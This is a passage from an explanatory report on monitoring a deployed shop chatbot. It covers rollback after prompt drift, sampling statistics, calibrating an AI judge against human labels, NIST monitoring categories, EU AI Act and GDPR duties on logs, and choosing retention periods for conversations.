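Chishti and colleagues point out that detecting drift does not determine how to respond to it, so an operator has to decide beforehand what to do when a change exceeds its limits. The remedies they list are editing the prompt, changing the surrounding process or switching to a fallback, followed by another round of testing.

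Suppose the shop gives version 42 of its system prompt to 10% of customers at nine in the morning. By three in the afternoon, the live date check has blocked an answer in 9 of the 60 guarantee conversations with the new prompt, compared with 16 of 540 with the old one. The rates are 15% and 3%, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance (z ≈ 4.4). The engineer on call then takes these steps:

1. She asks a reviewer to read the nine blocked answers, in case the date check is at fault rather than the chatbot. The answers really are wrong.
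2. She sends all guarantee questions from the affected customers to support staff. This limits the harm before anyone knows the cause.
3. She compares the failures with the normal conversations, field by field. Both groups used the same model, document index and servers, so the prompt is the likely cause.
4. She restores version 41. This takes minutes because the shop kept the old text.
5. The reviewers read the other 51 guarantee conversations from the new prompt, in under two hours. They find three wrong answers that the date check missed, and the privacy officer writes to those customers. After rulings such as *Moffatt*, repairing three kettles may be cheaper than arguing.
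6. An engineer adds the failed questions to the fixed test set. The product manager releases a corrected prompt only after it passes.

The engineer must be able to take the second and fourth steps without waiting for a meeting. Participants in the NIST workshops asked who could act on a finding, and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question.

Restoring a prompt does not help if the supplier has changed the model under the same name. The shop should therefore keep a second model that has already passed its tests. Otherwise, its only quick options are to narrow what the chatbot may answer or to hand more conversations to staff.

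### How many conversations to read

If the reviewers find a wrong answer in four of 200 randomly chosen conversations, the best estimate is that 2% of the day's conversations contain one, or 400 out of 20,000. Another random 200 could easily have contained two or seven. A *95% confidence interval* shows this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate about 95 times out of 100. One good method for small counts is Wilson's formula:

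[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.02, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.0%. The chatbot could therefore be giving wrong answers in 160 to 1,000 conversations a day. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), would give 0.1% to 3.9%, which is too low when errors are this rare. Even with no errors in a day's sample of 200, the true rate could be as high as 1.9%.

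If the same rate continues for a week, the reviewers will find 28 errors in 1,400 conversations, and the interval will narrow to about 1.4% to 2.9%. Reading seven times as many conversations makes the interval a little under three times narrower. Combining the days into one rate assumes that nothing important changed during the week. If the shop replaced its prompt on Thursday, it should calculate separate rates for before and after the change.

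A random sample of 200 conversations would give almost the same confidence interval whether it came from 20,000 conversations or two million. But a small category needs its own sample. If guarantee conversations made up 12% of traffic, a daily sample of 200 would include only about 24 of them on average.

The daily alert must also allow for chance. At a true error rate of 2%, a random sample of 200 will contain ten or more errors on about 0.7% of days, or nearly three times a year. An alert set at eight errors would go off by chance about 18 times a year. A threshold of ten is slower to catch real problems than a threshold of eight. If the error rate rose to 5%, the shop would have a 55% chance of an alert at ten errors on any one day and a 91% chance within three days.

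### Keeping random and targeted samples apart

The reviewers also read 100 conversations that the AI judge flagged, because these contain far more errors. If 25 of them are wrong, adding all 100 to the random sample would give 29 errors in 300, or 9.7%, almost five times the estimated rate. The figure would also rise whenever reviewers read more flagged conversations, even if the chatbot had not changed.

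The shop can combine the two samples if it knows how many conversations each one represents. Suppose the judge flagged 1,300 conversations that day and passed the other 18,700. If a quarter of the flagged ones are wrong, that makes 325 errors. The random 200 included 187 that the judge had passed, and one of these was wrong, which suggests about 100 errors among the 18,700. The total is 425, or 2.1% of all conversations that day. This works only if reviewers picked the 100 at random from all the flagged conversations. If they picked the strangest ones, the shop can't apply the 25% to all 1,300.

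Each reviewed record therefore needs a label for how the conversation was chosen. Thumbs-down ratings and customer complaints need their own labels, because the number of complaints depends partly on how many people bother to complain.

### Calibrating the AI judge

The judge reads every conversation, but the share it flags is not the error rate. To convert one into the other, the shop needs human labels. Reviewers label the random conversations without seeing the judge's verdict, and an engineer then calculates two figures: the judge's recall and the share of good conversations that it wrongly flags. The estimated error rate is

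(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge catches 80% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If it flags 6.5% of all conversations, the estimated error rate is (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 2%. If the flag rate rises only to 8%, the estimate doubles to 4%.

This estimate is sensitive to the judge's false-alarm rate, which a week's human labels, with about 1,372 good conversations, place between roughly 3.9% and 6.2%. If 6.5% of conversations are flagged, the error rate would be about 3.4% at the lower end and only about 0.4% at the upper end, a wider range than the human labels alone give. Recall is even less certain because the week's sample has only 28 bad conversations. If the judge caught 22 of them, its true recall could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The flagged conversations can't narrow this range because they include none that the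 judge missed.

The judge is much better than the reviewers at detecting change. A rise in its flag rate from 6.5% to 8% is unmistakable in 20,000 conversations, whereas the reviewers' sample of 200 would trigger an alert on only 28% of days at an error rate of 4%. So the shop should use reviewers to measure the error rate and the judge to detect changes in it. It should also pin the judge's version and have it grade the same 200 old conversations every week. If those grades shift, the judge has changed and the shop needs new labels.

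Human labels contain mistakes too. Both reviewers should label some of the same conversations separately each week. If they disagree about 3% of conversations, a measured error rate of 2% reflects the reviewers' mistakes as much as the chatbot's. A written rule for each common kind of question would reduce the disagreement. For questions about guarantees, the rule is simply to compare two dates.

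### The NIST categories and what practitioners lack

Rao and colleagues' report, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories, which an operator can use to check a plan for gaps.

| Category | Question | In the shop's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Daily review, fixed test set |
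| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Hourly counts by slice |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its answers good? | Ratings, referrals to staff |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Weekly review of rating clusters |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Limits on access and storage |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No check |

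A kettle shop can reasonably leave most of the last category to others. It could still compare error rates between languages, since one workshop participant asked how to tell whether some groups experience more harm than others. The human factors row is also thin, because ratings and referrals do not show whether a customer understood the answer or trusted it too much. Rao and colleagues suspect that researchers have neglected this category, which came up more often in the workshops than in the papers.

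The practitioners said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, baselines to compare with and thresholds for acting, and these complaints apply to the shop's plan too. No standard supports its alert threshold of ten errors in 200. The shop chose that threshold by deciding how many false alarms it could tolerate, and a hospital would probably choose differently.

Practitioners also lacked reliable ways to detect drift, and some described logs scattered across separate systems. In the shop, the chatbot, the document search, the order database and the rating button might each keep their own log. If the four logs don't record the same conversation ID, nobody can trace a thumbs-down to the page that caused it.

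Two of the problems they raised are harder to fix with software. Customers ignore automated surveys, or only the unhappy ones reply. Organisations also tend to measure what is easy to measure. The shop's hourly counts are cheap to produce and easy to display on a dashboard, so a manager could be tempted to keep them and cut the daily reading, which is the only part of the plan where people regularly check a random sample of answers.

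### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses one in its work.

| Article | Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life | Provider | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
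| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider | The same dates |
| 26 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and monitor the system in use | Deployer | The same dates |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, following a written plan | Provider | 2 August 2026 |

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the 2027 date applies to stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as employment, education and essential services. The 2028 date applies to systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed both dates. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory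 arrangements.

The delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, which includes Articles 12, 19 and 26 but not Article 72. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, therefore lists Article 72 as applicable since 2 August 2026 for providers of some high-risk systems in products. Article 72 may have little practical effect yet, because a main purpose of this monitoring is to check compliance with the delayed Chapter III requirements.

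Lawmakers did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, as the official text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But they allowed the European Commission to limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for systems in products, where other EU law gives at least equal protection.

A chatbot that answers questions about kettles is not high-risk, so none of the four articles binds the shop. If the chatbot began assessing customers' creditworthiness for paying in instalments, the shop would have to keep logs for at least six months. Article 12 covers the recording of events and does not require the full text of every conversation, so the log record without the text might be enough. Article 50 already matters to the shop because it requires that customers know they are talking to an AI system.

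### Data protection and the New York Times order

However, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. The GDPR sets no fixed number of days, so the shop has to choose a period, justify it and tell customers about it. Customers can ask for a copy of their data and, with some exceptions, for its deletion. The AI Act leaves these duties in place. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case notes that they are still under negotiation.

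The GDPR still applies to a pseudonymised log, because the shop can link the pseudonyms back to accounts. A log can also identify people without that link, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of activity may be enough. They also cite research in which software for detecting personal data missed much of the sensitive content in real chatbot conversations. For example, a customer might explain that she needs her kettle replaced quickly because she is recovering from an operation, and software that removes names and addresses would leave that in.

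A court can order a company to keep logs it planned to delete. In the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, the publishers argued that deleted chats could contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, so it had to keep conversations that users believed were gone. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the district judge upheld the order in June.

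OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the chats it had already saved. The court later ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

The order is relevant to companies that only rent a model because it covered chats sent through OpenAI's API, except from customers with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. If the shop had used that API without such an agreement, OpenAI would have had to preserve its customers' chats, regardless of the shop's own privacy notice. An operator should find out how long its supplier keeps data before publishing a retention period.

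### Keeping the full text or deleting it

Keeping the full text of conversations is useful because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. Jake Moffatt sent Air Canada his screenshot almost three months after the chat. A company that deleted everything after 30 days would have had only the customer's copy, and could not have searched for others who had received the same answer. Engineers also need old text to replay conversations with a new model, or to grade past answers with a better judge. Summaries such as Clio's cannot replace the full text, because they can leave out a false detail.

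One reason to delete conversations is the harm that a large archive of them can do. Thieves may copy it, curious employees may browse it, and a court may order the shop to hand it over. Customers write more freely to a chatbot than on a form, so the archive will contain information the shop never wanted. Conversations also become less useful with time, because after a year many of the products and policies they mention have changed.

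For the shop, the balance depends on the subject. A wrong answer about kettle colours does its harm within days, but a customer who hears in the first month that her guarantee lasts three years may not discover the mistake until the third year. The shop could use these periods:

| Data | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text of most conversations | 90 days | Complaints, searches after an incident, replays before an update |
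| Text about guarantees, refunds and prices | Three years | Customers may rely on these answers for a long time |
| Log records without text | 13 months | Comparison with the same month a year earlier |
| Reviewed random sample, with personal details removed | 13 months | Calibrating a new judge |

Three years is a long time to hold personal data, and a regulator might object. The shop could instead email customers a transcript of any conversation about a guarantee and delete its own copy after 90 days. The customer would then have the evidence, but the shop could no longer search for other customers who got the same wrong answer. It could reduce that loss by keeping the check results and the IDs of the retrieved passages, which contain none of the customer's words.

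Deletion should run automatically, since busy staff will forget it. The software also needs a way to exempt particular conversations when a customer complains or a court issues an order. The shop should store these separately, where reviewers and engineers cannot use them for routine work, and delete them once the dispute is over.
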